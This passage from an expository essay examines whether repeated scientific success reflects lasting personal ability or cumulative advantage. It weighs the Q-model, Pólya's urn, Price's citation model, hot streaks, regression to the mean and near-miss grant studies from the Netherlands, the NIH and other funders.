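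In the $Q$-model, doubling one's papers raises the citations of the best one by about the same proportion whatever one's $Q$. Sinatra and colleagues conclude that hard work cannot do much for a scientist with a low $Q$, but they are comparing absolute gains. They calculate that a physicist with a $Q$ of 1.2 needs at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while an equally prolific one with a $Q$ of 10 can expect one with 250. If both double their output, the best paper gains seven citations in the first case and more than 50 in the second, which is an increase of a fifth or a little more in both. A $Q$ of 10 is also three standard deviations above average, a level that perhaps four of the 2,887 physicists reach.

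### Does Q stay put, and does it predict prizes?

If $Q$ is a lasting personal factor, it should be the same early and late in a career. For the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the group estimated $Q$ separately from the first and second halves of their output. In 95.1% of cases, the two estimates differed by no more than they do when the order of the papers is shuffled. There was also no general drift up or down. In a test using a moving window of 30 papers, the estimates for about a quarter of the physicists varied more than a constant $Q$ allows, though never by much.

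Comparing the halves cannot detect small changes in one person's $Q$. With 25 papers in each half, luck alone will make the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.7 or more about one time in twenty, so a physicist who became 30% better with experience would usually appear constant. The test does rule out a $Q$ that typically doubles or halves.

Predictions about individuals are less reliable than the researchers' summary suggests. They report that the error in $Q$ falls below 10% after 20 papers, which is hard to reconcile with their own variances, since luck still shifts an average of 20 papers by about 20% either way. They also used each physicist's first 20 papers to forecast the *h-index* (the largest number $h$ such that $h$ papers have at least $h$ citations each) after 40. The true value fell within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of physicists. That figure would be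 about 95% if the model had the uncertainty right, so something besides a constant $Q$ and independent luck is affecting these careers.

To test $Q$ against something other than citations, the group ranked the physicists by $Q$, number of papers, total citations, most cited paper and h-index, and checked how well each ranking picked out the Nobel laureates. $Q$ did best and the number of papers worst. $Q$ also did best when the group used only early-career papers, which matters because a Nobel Prize itself attracts citations.

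Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, thinks the ranking makes $Q$ look like a better predictor than it is. The group's graph shows every laureate in roughly the top quarter, but laureates are so rare that nearly everyone else in that quarter is not one. Reading numbers off the published graphs, he estimated that the sample had 25 laureates and about 2,890 others, and that the 25 physicists with the highest $Q$ included five of the laureates. That gives a correlation of 0.19, which he calls only about as strong as the weak link between fame and quality in books. But 25 physicists chosen at random would include 0.2 laureates on average, less than a twentieth as many, so $Q$ reflects something the Nobel committee also values, even if it is a poor way to pick the winner.

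Erkol, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency pays off in science*, ran a tougher test of how well $Q$ separates laureates in three fields from thousands of scientists with Google Scholar profiles. On their measure, perfect sorting scores 1 and guessing scores between 0.01 and 0.02. $Q$ scored 0.08 in physics, 0.13 in chemistry and 0.26 in medicine, while a plain average of citations per paper scored 0.42, 0.32 and 0.68. $Q$ did better on the papers that laureates had published before their prizewinning work, matching the plain average in medicine but trailing it in chemistry. A version of $Q$ that used raw lifetime citations also did much better, so the result depends heavily on how citations are counted.

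The measures that did best in Erkol and colleagues' test rewarded a steady run of well-cited papers over a single very highly cited one. This supports the idea behind $Q$ more than its particular formula. Their exception is the physicist John Kosterlitz, who won the Nobel Prize in 2016 with one very highly cited paper and an otherwise fairly ordinary record. Northwestern University's *Nobel prizewinners have different career patterns than peers* (2020) likewise describes laureates as ahead of their peers in both the number and impact of their papers from early in their careers.

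### Film, music and books

Janosov and colleagues applied the Q-model to 28 kinds of creative career. They replaced citations with the number of IMDb ratings for films, Goodreads ratings for books, and plays for songs. Their *randomness index* is luck's share of the variance in log impact (0.82 in the physicists' data). It fell between 0.51 and 0.56 in all 28 careers. It was lowest in classical music and hip-hop and highest in space science and astronomy. Theoretical computer science (0.52) was close to art direction in films.

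Their figures for physics imply 0.54, far below 0.82. With their variances, a physicist two standard deviations above average in $Q$ would reach the median physicist's one-in-740 level about 90 times as often, rather than 15 times. The two groups used different databases, and Janosov and colleagues rescaled all the impact counts before fitting, to make films comparable with physics papers. The rescaling subtracts the smallest value in each field, which can greatly change the logarithms of small counts. Their fit also leaves a slight negative correlation between $Q$ and luck, though the model requires the two to be uncorrelated.

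The physicists' own fit seems safer to use for scientists, and other evidence is closer to it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, estimate that lasting differences between programmers account for about a quarter of the variance in a software project's impact. Still, the multiplier could be 15 or 90, which is a wide range for a forecast.

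Data from the arts also show that $Q$ can reflect things other than skill. Among film directors, Christopher Nolan has the highest $Q$, at 1,719, while Michael Curtiz, who made *Casablanca*, has 4.8. Janosov and colleagues treat Curtiz as a man with one lucky hit, but he died in 1962, and the IMDb users who supply the ratings mostly watch newer films, so Nolan scores higher partly because he was born later. In physics, too, citation habits differ between decades and subfields, and the main analysis used raw citation counts. Sinatra and colleagues say that adjusting for the year of publication did not change their conclusions.

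### What else Q could be

The 2,887 physicists are about 1% of those in the database, and all of them lasted 20 years. People who left early are missing, and many of them may have left because their first papers had little impact. Sinatra and colleagues reply that the random-impact rule also holds when they include everyone. But in *Publish or Perish*, a study of 5.6 million articles in biomedicine, the field Amodei has in mind, Yu, Marschke and colleagues found that the quality of a scientist's work declines steadily over a career. This is easy to miss because abler authors go on publishing for longer. A decline that everyone shares would not change the differences between scientists, but it would mean that $Q$ is not constant. A sample of survivors would also understate how widely scientists differ, because the weakest drop out.

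The Matthew effect is a more serious rival explanation. Simkin argues in his 2020 article that if $Q$ is an ability at all, it is mostly an ability to market. He points to the supplement of Janosov and colleagues, where the number of ratings a book has on Goodreads is almost unrelated to how high the ratings are (correlation 0.02). For films, the correlation with critics' scores is 0.15. The analogy with physics is loose, because readers mostly rate books they expected to like, which hides differences in quality, while a physicist who cites a paper has often used it. Still, it does establish that one person can be consistently more popular than another without the audience thinking the work any better.

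Simkin's 2021 article proposes a mechanism. He and a colleague had earlier traced identical misprints from one reference list to the next and estimated that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. In his simulation, 1,000 equally talented scientists publish 25 papers each. Papers then gain citations by copying, and a citation is more likely to be copied if the cited author already has many. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist ended up with three or more of the 25 most cited papers, compared with about 0.2% if those papers were chosen at random.

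So differences that look personal can grow out of early luck, as in the urn model. But all the papers in Simkin's simulation appear at once, so his scientists have no early or late career. If they published one paper after another, the lucky ones' later papers should do better than their earlier ones. Sinatra and colleagues looked for such a rise after the biggest hit and did not find it. Simkin also accepts that copying does not explain everything, since 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are among the most cited 1% of mathematicians.

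This reply does not rule out an advantage that is present from the first paper. A student of a famous adviser at a leading department starts with attention, equipment and good colleagues, and may keep them for life. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how $Q$ depends on education or institution, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected those instead of ability. They found that leaving out any one collaborator changes a scientist's $Q$ very little, but this does not remove the effect of a whole department. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Barabási describes $Q$ as a mixture of ability, education and knowledge, while Sinatra says "This is not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and mentions institution, location and gender as things it may reflect.

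Suppose half of the variance in $Q$ comes from position and half from skill. Two physicists in equally good positions, one with median skill and the other two standard deviations above it, would then differ by a factor of 1.9 in typical citations instead of 2.5. The more skilled one would reach the one-in-740 level about 7 times as often, instead of 15 times.

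## Telling lasting differences from success that breeds success

A physicist's steady $Q$ could reflect a lasting trait or an early success that made later ones easier. Citations do not rise after a physicist's biggest hit, which is evidence against a strong boost from any single paper, but an advantage could still build up in small steps.

### One record, two explanations

George Pólya's urn, which produced counts of repeat discoverers like those expected from fixed, unequal chances, can also model a single career. Here the urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Each time a scientist writes a paper, she draws a ball at random, and white means a hit. She then returns the ball with another of the same colour, so each hit raises the chance that her next paper is a hit, and each miss lowers it.

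The chance of hit, hit, miss is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The chance of hit, miss, hit is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Only the totals matter. Any particular sequence with $h$ hits and $m$ misses has probability

$$\frac{h!\,m!}{(h+m+1)!}$$

Now suppose there is no feedback at all. Each scientist has a fixed chance $p$ of writing a hit, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, and which never changes. For a known $p$, the sequence has probability $p^h(1-p)^m$. Averaging over all the values that $p$ might have gives

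$$\int_0^1 p^h(1-p)^m\,dp = \frac{h!\,m!}{(h+m+1)!}$$

For two hits and a miss, the integral is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, as before. The two formulas agree for sequences of every length, so no statistical test on the records can distinguish the two models.

The two models also give the same forecasts. After $h$ hits in $n$ papers, the chance that the next paper is a hit is $(h+1)/(n+2)$ in both, or 4/5 after three hits out of three. In the urn model, the three hits raised the scientist's chance of another, while in the fixed-chance model they only make it likely that her $p$ was high from the beginning. A university that wants to hire people who will do well can use the forecast without knowing which model is true.

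The urn fits real data quite easily. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, counted how many papers each researcher in Ireland had each year in the most cited tenth of Irish-led papers in their subject. Among researchers still publishing in 2025, 36% of those who had such a paper in just one of the years from 2022 to 2024 had another in 2025. The figure was 48% for those who had done so in two of the years and 66% for those who had done so in all three. An urn that starts with 1.4 white balls and 2.3 black ones predicts 36%, 51% and 66% (the arithmetic works with fractions of a ball). A model that gives each researcher a fixed chance of success predicts the same figures if those chances vary suitably across researchers.

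An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. If a funder tosses a coin to decide which of two equal scientists gets a grant, the urn model predicts that the winner will do better afterwards, while the fixed-chance model predicts no difference. Studies of grants and prizes try to approximate this random assignment. Researchers who have only career records must make an assumption about how feedback works that rules out urns like Pólya's.

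### Accidents, unemployment and citations

Statisticians faced this problem long before anyone applied it to scientists. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) asked why some people have repeated accidents or repeated attacks of a disease. People might differ in how prone they are, or one accident might make another more likely. If each person has a steady accident rate, and rates vary across people along a skewed curve called a gamma distribution, the accident counts follow a negative binomial distribution. The counts also follow a negative binomial distribution if everyone starts at the same rate $a$ and a person's rate rises by $b$ after every accident.

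Timing helps distinguish the two explanations here, unlike in Pólya's case. If people merely differ, the average number of accidents per year stays the same. If each accident makes another more likely, the average total after $t$ years is $(a/b)(e^{bt}-1)$, where $a$ is the starting yearly rate and $b$ is the amount each accident adds to it. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, people average 1.05 accidents in the first year and 2.6 in the tenth. But a rising average proves contagion only if nothing else changed over the ten years, and scientists usually get larger laboratories as they age, whether or not they have had a hit.

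In 1943 the mathematician William Feller distinguished "true" contagion, where one event causes the next, from "apparent" contagion, where people differ in how prone they are to the event. Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) raised the same question about unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, and economists still use Heckman's terms for the two explanations, heterogeneity (who these people are) and state dependence (what losing a job did to them).

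Price, whose figures on scientists' output made Lotka's law famous, published a model in 1976 in which success breeds success among papers. Every paper starts with one ball. A new paper makes $R$ references, each by drawing a ball at random, and the paper whose ball comes up gains another. Price changed Pólya's rules in one respect, since a paper that nobody cites does not pile up balls against itself. The share of papers holding $n$ balls settles at

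$$f(n) = \left(1+\tfrac{1}{R}\right)B\!\left(n,\,2+\tfrac{1}{R}\right),$$

where $B$ is the beta function. When $R$ is very large, this is close to $1/(n(n+1))$, so half the papers have one ball, a sixth have two and a twelfth have three. Far out in the tail, the share falls as $n$ to the power $-(2+1/R)$. Ten references per paper give an exponent of 2.1, close to the 2 in Lotka's law.

All the papers in Price's model are equally good, so extreme inequality does not require differences in quality. It does not rule them out, though, because a suitable spread of fixed differences would produce the same curve. The model is more useful for its prediction that older papers do better. A paper published when the literature was a tenth of its present size has, on average, about eight times as many balls as one that has just appeared. If a career worked like that, a scientist's earliest papers would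 be her most cited. Physicists' careers do not show this pattern. Ibrahim and Zaki found a tiny lean toward early work among open-source programmers. A programmer's biggest hit came on average 54.8% of the way through their list of works, compared with the 56.2% expected by chance.

### Whether inequality grows with career age

In 1974 the sociologists Paul Allison and John Stewart proposed a test of whether success breeds success. If scientists gain more the more they already have, inequality among those who started together should rise as their careers progress. Allison and Stewart compared scientists of different ages at a single time, and a follow-up in 1982 used true cohorts. Kwiek and Roszka point out that accumulated advantage cannot explain why the youngest scientists already differ so much, a limit that has been clear since the early work.

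Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, applied the test to 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship. They grouped the researchers by years since the PhD and calculated the *Gini index* of publications in each group. The index is 0 when everyone has the same number of publications and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of them. It rose almost linearly with years since the PhD, by 0.019 per decade. The pattern was clear in biology, engineering and health sciences but weak in the applied social sciences and the humanities. The index for number of co-authors was higher, at about 0.6, but followed no steady trend.

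At that rate, an index of around 0.4 would rise by less than 0.06 in thirty years, so most of the inequality is already present in the youngest groups. That fits lasting differences better than a process in which everyone starts equal. But everyone in the sample had at least ten papers and had been selected by a committee, which excludes the least productive people at every age and probably more of them among the young. The age groups also contain different people from different generations, so part of the trend may come from changes in Brazilian science.

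The test has a deeper weakness, which Pólya's urn exposes. After $n$ papers, every number of hits from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, and the Gini index of the hit totals is

$$\frac{n+2}{3(n+1)}$$

This equals 0.5 after one paper and 0.36 after ten, and it falls towards 0.33. Success breeding success is the only mechanism in the urn, yet inequality falls as careers go on, because early totals are mostly chance and later ones average it out. Flat or falling inequality therefore doesn't rule out cumulative advantage. Nor does rising inequality prove it, because if able scientists also learn faster, they will pull away from the rest without any help from their reputations.

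### Whether the resemblance between works fades

A boost from success might wear off, while a lasting trait should not. If so, a scientist's works will resemble each other most when they are close together in the career, and the resemblance will sink towards a floor as they get further apart. Let $r(k)$ be the correlation between the impacts of two works by the same person that are $k$ places apart. The decay test fits

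$$r(k) = A + B\rho^k$$

Here $A$ is the lasting part of the correlation, $B$ is the size of the fading part (often called momentum), and $\rho$, a number below 1, sets how fast that part fades. With $A = 0.2$, $B = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.4 between neighbouring works, 0.25 between works three places apart, and almost exactly 0.2 between works ten places apart.

The test assumes that the advantage from past success fades. It doesn't fade in Pólya's urn, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same color. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colors, any two draws correlate at 1/3, however many draws separate them. The test would give $A = 1/3$ and $B = 0$, wrongly attributing the whole correlation to lasting differences. A permanent job that someone won through one lucky paper would also be counted as a lasting difference. The test can also overstate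 the effect of past success, because $B$ rises when a scientist's ability slowly changes or when they write several papers in a row on one fashionable topic, even if no success caused another.

#### The test on open-source careers

Ibrahim and Zaki built their study around this test. They reconstructed programmers' careers between January 2015 and September 2025 from the public log of GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers store their code. They counted one person's contribution to one project as a work, and measured its impact by the number of other software packages that depend on it five years later, directly or through one package in between. They took the logarithm of each work's impact and compared it with the typical value for the same year and programming ecosystem. They registered their main analysis and its variants in advance, and set aside half of the programmers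 to check the results.

The main analysis covers 14,091 careers of at least five works and gives a lasting part $A$ of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.29. The 13,957 careers in the held-out half also gave 0.25. This is somewhat more than the 18% that $Q$ explains among physicists. The estimate was above zero in all 54 versions of the analysis, but in the half analysed first it ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 depending on how credit was shared and impact measured. Splitting credit equally among a project's main contributors gave the lowest values.

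Their headline result is that the lasting factor accounts for only about a fifth of the persistence in a programmer's impact, and momentum for the rest. The figure is $A/(A+B)$, which is 0.25 divided by 1.34, or 0.19. This is a poor measure because $A+B$ is the fitted correlation at a distance of zero, and no correlation can exceed 1. From one step onwards the fading part is nearly gone, and their own graph shows it dying out within a single step, so most of the persistence that can be observed in these careers is lasting. If $\rho$ were 0.1, for instance, neighbouring works would correlate at 0.36, and the lasting part would make up 70% of that. At two steps apart it would make up 96%.

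The 0.19 estimate is also sensitive to missing data. Nobody recorded which packages depended on which between January 2020 and August 2022, so Ibrahim and Zaki interpolated the missing data. Interpolated values are smoother than real ones, and this smoothness inflates the estimate of momentum. When they excluded the interpolated years, the lasting share of persistence rose from 0.19 to 1.00 in one half of the data and from 0.18 to 0.35 in the other. $A$ changed little, to 0.31 and 0.27. So the size of the lasting part is fairly well established for these programmers, but its share of persistence could be anywhere from 0.18 to 1.00.

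They also tried the method on simulated careers before real ones. Some of the simulated programmers had no lasting differences, only cumulative advantage, and the method was designed to report no lasting part for them. The simulated advantage must have been the kind that fades, because the method would have failed this check on Pólya's urn. For real programmers, they treat the lasting factor as a mixture of skill, visibility and standing on the platform, and do not try to separate them.

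#### Splitting careers in half

A simpler check ignores the order of the works. Ibrahim and Zaki divided each career at random into two halves and correlated the average impact in one with the average in the other. The correlation was 0.36 in the main analysis and 0.35 in the half of the data they had set aside. It depends on how many works each half of a career contains, just as the reliability of $Q$ rises with the number of papers.

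The typical split-half correlation was 0.53 for their longest careers, those with ten works or more, and 0.29 when they included careers of only three works. The typical $A$ was between 0.17 and 0.18 in both cases. With an $A$ of 0.17 and five works in each half, the reliability formula gives 0.51, so the two methods agree well.

The split-half test is good at ruling out noise but cannot rule out momentum. A random split often puts neighbouring works in different halves, so any success they share through momentum also raises the correlation between the halves. Comparing the early half of a career with the late half, as Sinatra and colleagues did for $Q$, is better at ruling out momentum that fades, but it cannot rule out an advantage that arrives in the first few years and stays.

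#### The same programmers after ChatGPT

AI coding tools may have changed the lasting differences between programmers, shrinking them if the tools help weaker programmers most or widening them if they help strong programmers most. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same people before 2020 and after January 2023. Among the 421 programmers in the reserved half with long enough careers in both periods, $A$ rose from 0.29 to 0.38.

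Ageing could also change $A$ over a career, so they ran the same comparison on people who joined in 2015 and 2016, dividing their careers at July 2017, long before any such tool existed. $A$ rose by 0.06 in this group too. After subtracting the effect of ageing, the change was 0.035 (confidence interval −0.22 to +0.23). The rise disappeared when they compared people's later works with an equal number of works from the end of the earlier period.

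They detected no change in the AI era, but the data cannot exclude a rise or fall of 0.1 or even 0.2, which would be large for a quantity that starts near 0.3. They also could not see who used AI tools. Because they studied who ends up on top, $A$ would not move if everyone's work improved by the same proportion, so the result is no evidence about how much the tools speed up programming.

### Hot streaks

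Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* that a person's level changes over a career, whereas the Q-model and the lasting part $A$ both treat it as constant. They collected the auction prices of 3,480 artists, the film ratings of 6,233 directors and the citations of 20,040 scientists. Each of a person's three best works came at a random point in the career, consistent with the random-impact rule, but the three tended to come close together. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as in a random ordering of the same papers. The ratio was 1.48 for artists and 1.42 for directors.

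A model with a fixed personal level and fresh luck for each work reproduces the random timing but not the clustering. Liu and colleagues reproduced the clustering by letting each person's level rise once, stay high for a while and then fall back. When they fitted this model to individual careers, 90% of scientists had at least one such hot streak, and about two-thirds of those had exactly one. Streaks started at random points and most commonly lasted a little under four years. Scientists published no more papers during a streak than at other times.

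The 90% figure is somewhat doubtful, because a model designed to find a good stretch will tend to find one even in a shuffled career. The evidence for clustering is stronger, though the effect is modest. In a career of 50 papers, chance would put the top two next to each other 4% of the time, and a ratio of 1.57 raises that to about 6%.

Success breeding success doesn't explain the details of streaks very well. The biggest hit was about as likely to come before the second biggest as after it. A good period that produced both explains this more easily than one hit causing the other. A rich new topic, a new instrument or the right collaborator could create such a period. In the decay test, a streak would count towards the fading part $B$.

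Streaks are a third possible explanation for repeat discoveries, besides lasting ability and self-reinforcing reputation. A streak could explain two discoveries made within a few years of each other, but it can't easily explain most of the double Nobel laureates. John Bardeen worked on the transistor in 1947 and on the theory of superconductivity ten years later. Sanger's two prizes were for work done about twenty years apart, and so were Sharpless's. Whatever helped them the second time had either lasted that long or come back.

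### How often top scientists stay on top

Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes*, tracked 320,564 scientists from 38 mostly rich countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. They ranked the scientists in each discipline by output in early, middle and late career, giving more weight to papers in prestigious journals. Of those in the top tenth in mid-career, 52% had been there early on, and of those in the top tenth late in their careers, 54% had been there in mid-career. Picking people at random would give 10%. Only 162 of the 32,063 mid-career top performers, or about one in 200, had been in the bottom tenth early on.

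The 66% of French physicists who stayed top performers were in the top quarter, not the top tenth, so chance alone would give 25%. That makes the French figure less impressive than it looks next to Kwiek and Szymula's. But their figures are biased, because their sample leaves out anyone who started at the top and quit. It includes only scientists who lasted 25 years and were still publishing in 2023.

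Kwiek (2026), in *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?*, looked at the annual lists of the world's 2% most cited scientists from 2019 to 2024. About 41% of the people who appeared at all appeared only once, and 12% were on all six lists. Between 24% and 28% dropped off each year until 2023. More than 40% dropped off between the last two lists, probably more because of the records than because of changes among the scientists, since Kwiek had to match people across years by name and year of first publication.

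If everyone on the 2019 list had faced those same drop-out rates, about 17% would have been on all six lists. The true share was about 33%, so some people were much less likely to drop off than others. Each earlier year on the list also went with 38% lower odds of dropping off. This could be advantage building up, but it could also arise if people differ from the start, because those most likely to drop off leave first and those who remain were always the least likely to leave. The same problem arises in Heckman's work on unemployed workers. The lists also count new citations to old papers, so one famous paper from 1995 can keep its author there for years without any new success.

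#### Regression to the mean

The best performers usually do less well the next time, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. People reach the top through a mixture of lasting advantage and luck, and the luck does not carry over. On a bell curve, the average member of the top tenth is 1.75 standard deviations above the middle. The overlap that Kwiek and Szymula found corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.8 between one career stage and the next. With a correlation of 0.77, the same people should average 1.35 standard deviations above the middle at the next stage. They would still be far ahead, and their average could fall this much without any of them losing ability.

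Regression to the mean also works backwards in time, which is the easiest way to recognise it. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin selected researchers who scored more than 4 in a given year, equivalent to roughly four papers in the most cited tenth, then looked at the same people in other years.

| Year | Median score of the 29 researchers at the top in 2022 | Median score of the 26 researchers at the top in 2025 |
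|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The 2022 group's decline and the 2025 group's rise both come largely from choosing people by their best year. Someone who saw only one group might conclude that success makes people complacent, in the first case, or that success had been building on success for three years, in the second. Studies that follow prizewinners before and after the prize have the same problem unless they compare the winners with equally good people who did not win.

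If each author's underlying level were constant, regression to the mean would produce a sudden drop to a steady value, but these medians slope. The years nearest the peak are the most like it, so part of the advantage seems to fade, perhaps because papers from one project or grant come out together. The groups are small, and each Irish author gets full credit for a shared paper, which favours members of large teams. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin conclude that writing several highly cited papers in a year takes a lasting capacity. They leave open whether that capacity comes from skill, funding, seniority or the size of the research group.

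### The range that remains

The tests that look at individual works all find lasting differences between scientists, and all find that luck plays a larger part. Their estimates of the size of the lasting differences vary, which matters a great deal for rare hits. The table repeats the comparison between the median scientist and one two standard deviations above the median in the lasting factor, for a hit that the median scientist achieves once in 740 works.

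| Lasting share of the variance in log impact | Where the figure comes from | How much more often the stronger scientist gets the hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Software, lowest variant in the half analysed first | 6 times |
| 0.18 | Physics papers, Q-model | 15 times |
| 0.25 | Software, main analysis | 24 times |
| 0.31 | Software, without the filled-in years | 36 times |

The software figures may not apply to biology, where projects take longer and need far more equipment. The figures also include many works that no other package uses, and Ibrahim and Zaki think this lowers the estimate.

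The larger uncertainty is whether the lasting differences come from ability or from an advantage that earlier success brought, such as a permanent post. Fading momentum seems too brief to explain successes decades apart, so a feedback explanation of the most famous repeaters needs an advantage that persists. Neither the decay test nor the split-half test can distinguish such an advantage from ability.

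## Measuring the advantage that recognition confers

To separate ability from the advantage of early success, researchers look for pairs of scientists who were equally good until one of them won a prize or grant, and then follow both careers.

The classic account of how success in science leads to more success is Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). It draws on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little, mostly when the two write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. One laureate remembered a man who had an idea for an experiment but could find nobody to run it. Three others later ran it and won the Nobel Prize, while the man with the idea got little credit. Merton took the laureates' accounts seriously because the unfairness they described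 benefited them.

Recognition can change how much credit a scientist gets for the same work, the money, posts and collaborators the scientist can get, and the scientist's later discoveries. Extra credit only makes scientists look like repeat discoverers, because the second discovery was either somebody else's or no better than work that went unnoticed. Money and good students can lead to a real second discovery, but one that owes more to resources than to intelligence.

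Merton's own figures on resources show why the advantage of recognition is hard to measure. Six American universities trained 22% of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences and 69% of those who later won Nobel Prizes. A graduate of one of the six was about eight times as likely to win as a graduate from elsewhere. But those universities could also choose the strongest students, and the figures don't separate the effect of teaching from that of selection.

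### Papers written before the honour

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, appoints leading biologists as investigators for five years at a time and gives them large research budgets. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, followed 424 scientists appointed between 1984 and 2003. The money could have improved the scientists' later papers, so the economists concentrated on papers already in print, which the appointment could make more visible but not better.

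They looked for a match for each paper among the work of 2,375 biologists who had won smaller early-career prizes. The match had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, list the scientist in the same position, and have nearly the same number of citations up to the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers. If the paired papers are equally good, any gap in citations that opens after the appointment is the effect of the scientist's new status.

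Papers from the year just before the appointment benefited from it, receiving an average of 24 more citations than their twins over the next ten years. The twins averaged 68, so the gain was 35%, enough to lift a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. For papers that were two or more years old at the appointment, there is no gap in the graphs, although a regression showed some gain for papers five years old.

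Even the 35% may be too high. A paper that is a few months old has hardly any citation history to match on, and recent papers are probably the ones that persuaded the selection committee. If the committee recognised important work early, those papers would have received more citations than their matched papers anyway. Azoulay and colleagues checked that the extra citations did not come from members of the scientific elite, from whom the committee is drawn, but this does not show that the paired papers were equally good.

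MIT News reported an overall boost of 12% when the journal version came out. In the working paper, 12% is the gap between papers written after the appointment and papers by similar scientists. More than a third of that gap disappeared when the comparison was limited to papers in the same journal, so studies that match people but not papers will tend to exaggerate the effect of fame.

The boost was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on new topics or drawing on distant fields, and smaller for scientists who were older or already highly cited. Readers seem to rely on an author's reputation when they cannot easily judge the work. A repeat discoverer's eminence should shrink the boost, but the unfamiliarity of a new laboratory tool should increase it.

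Matched papers can't be used to measure how fame affects credit among Merton's rival discoverers, since the two papers in a pair report different findings. As a rough calculation of how much rivalry could matter, suppose a third of major discoveries have two independent claimants, and that a famous claimant gets the credit three times out of four when fair judging would give it half the time. A famous scientist who actually had a part in twelve discoveries would then get credit for eleven, only 10% more than the ten that fair judging would give. The distortion would be much larger if famous scientists also received credit for work that their students or junior collaborators did, which Merton's laureates said happened often.

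### Grants won and lost by a hair

Grants let researchers study the effect of access to money. A funder ranks the proposals and pays for them from the top until the budget runs out. Because reviewers' scores are imprecise, applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff are about equally good, and which of them gets the money is close to random. A *near-miss comparison* follows both groups. Its result applies only to people near the cutoff, and is trustworthy only if researchers keep track of everyone, including those who give up.

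Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists, which had distributed €2.4 billion since 2000. Recent PhDs compete for an early-career grant of €250,000 and can later apply for a mid-career grant of up to €800,000. Of those who narrowly won the first grant, 26% went on to win the second, against 10% of those who narrowly lost. After eight years, not counting the first grant, the narrow winners had collected over twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. By 2018, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, against 19% of the narrow losers.

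Pólya's urn predicts this. The losers also gave up more often, with 40% applying for the mid-career grant compared with 59% of the winners. Among those who applied, 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded a quarter of the time, about 15% of them would have won the second grant. Discouragement therefore explains roughly five points of the sixteen-point gap between the shares of winners and losers who won the second grant. The rest could come from panels that favoured earlier winners, or from winners using the first grant to prepare better proposals.

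Winners of the early-career grant got more money and better jobs than the losers, but showed no visible difference in number of papers, citations or h-index. That result counts against the other two effects of recognition, better work and more attention from readers, because either would have raised citations.

#### A smaller effect across six funders

The advantage is considerably smaller outside the Netherlands. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 109,624 applications to fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who had won early-career funding won later funding, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the probability that winners had no advantage was about 9%. Most of the eleven-point gap therefore reflects differences between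 the applicants.

Traag and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all applicants. The results suggested that earlier funding made people more likely to apply again but did not raise their review scores. After five years, 36% of average-quality winners had applied again, compared with 29% of losers of similar quality.

Several features of the funding systems could explain why the Dutch effect was so much larger. One programme dominates early-career funding in the Netherlands, so a loser there has few alternatives. Canada's health research agency, one of the six funders, offers bridge grants to strong applicants who narrowly miss, and the advantage of winning was less evident there. The methods also differed, because the Dutch programme has a strict cut-off, while for most of the others the researchers had to estimate where the line lay. They also followed people only within one funder,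 so a loser who found money elsewhere looks like someone who gave up, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

#### Do narrow losers do better work?

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. The grant was worth $1.3 million over five years on average. In the first five years, applicants who narrowly missed the grant received $0.27 million less NIH money per person than those who narrowly won it. In the next five years, the two groups received about the same amount.

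The losers who stayed in the NIH system published as many papers as the winners, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. But a narrow loss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points.

If the weaker losers left, those who remained would look better even though nobody had improved. The gap seems at first too large to explain this way. Suppose that the losers started with the winners' hit rate of 13.3%, that everyone published the same number of papers, and that 12 in every 100 losers left, none of whom would ever have written a highly cited paper. The remaining 88 would have a hit rate of 13.3/0.88, or 15.1%, still below the losers' actual 16.1%. Wang and colleagues made a similar check by removing the winners with the fewest hits until equal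 shares of both groups remained, and the losers were still ahead. They concluded that failure probably made people stronger.

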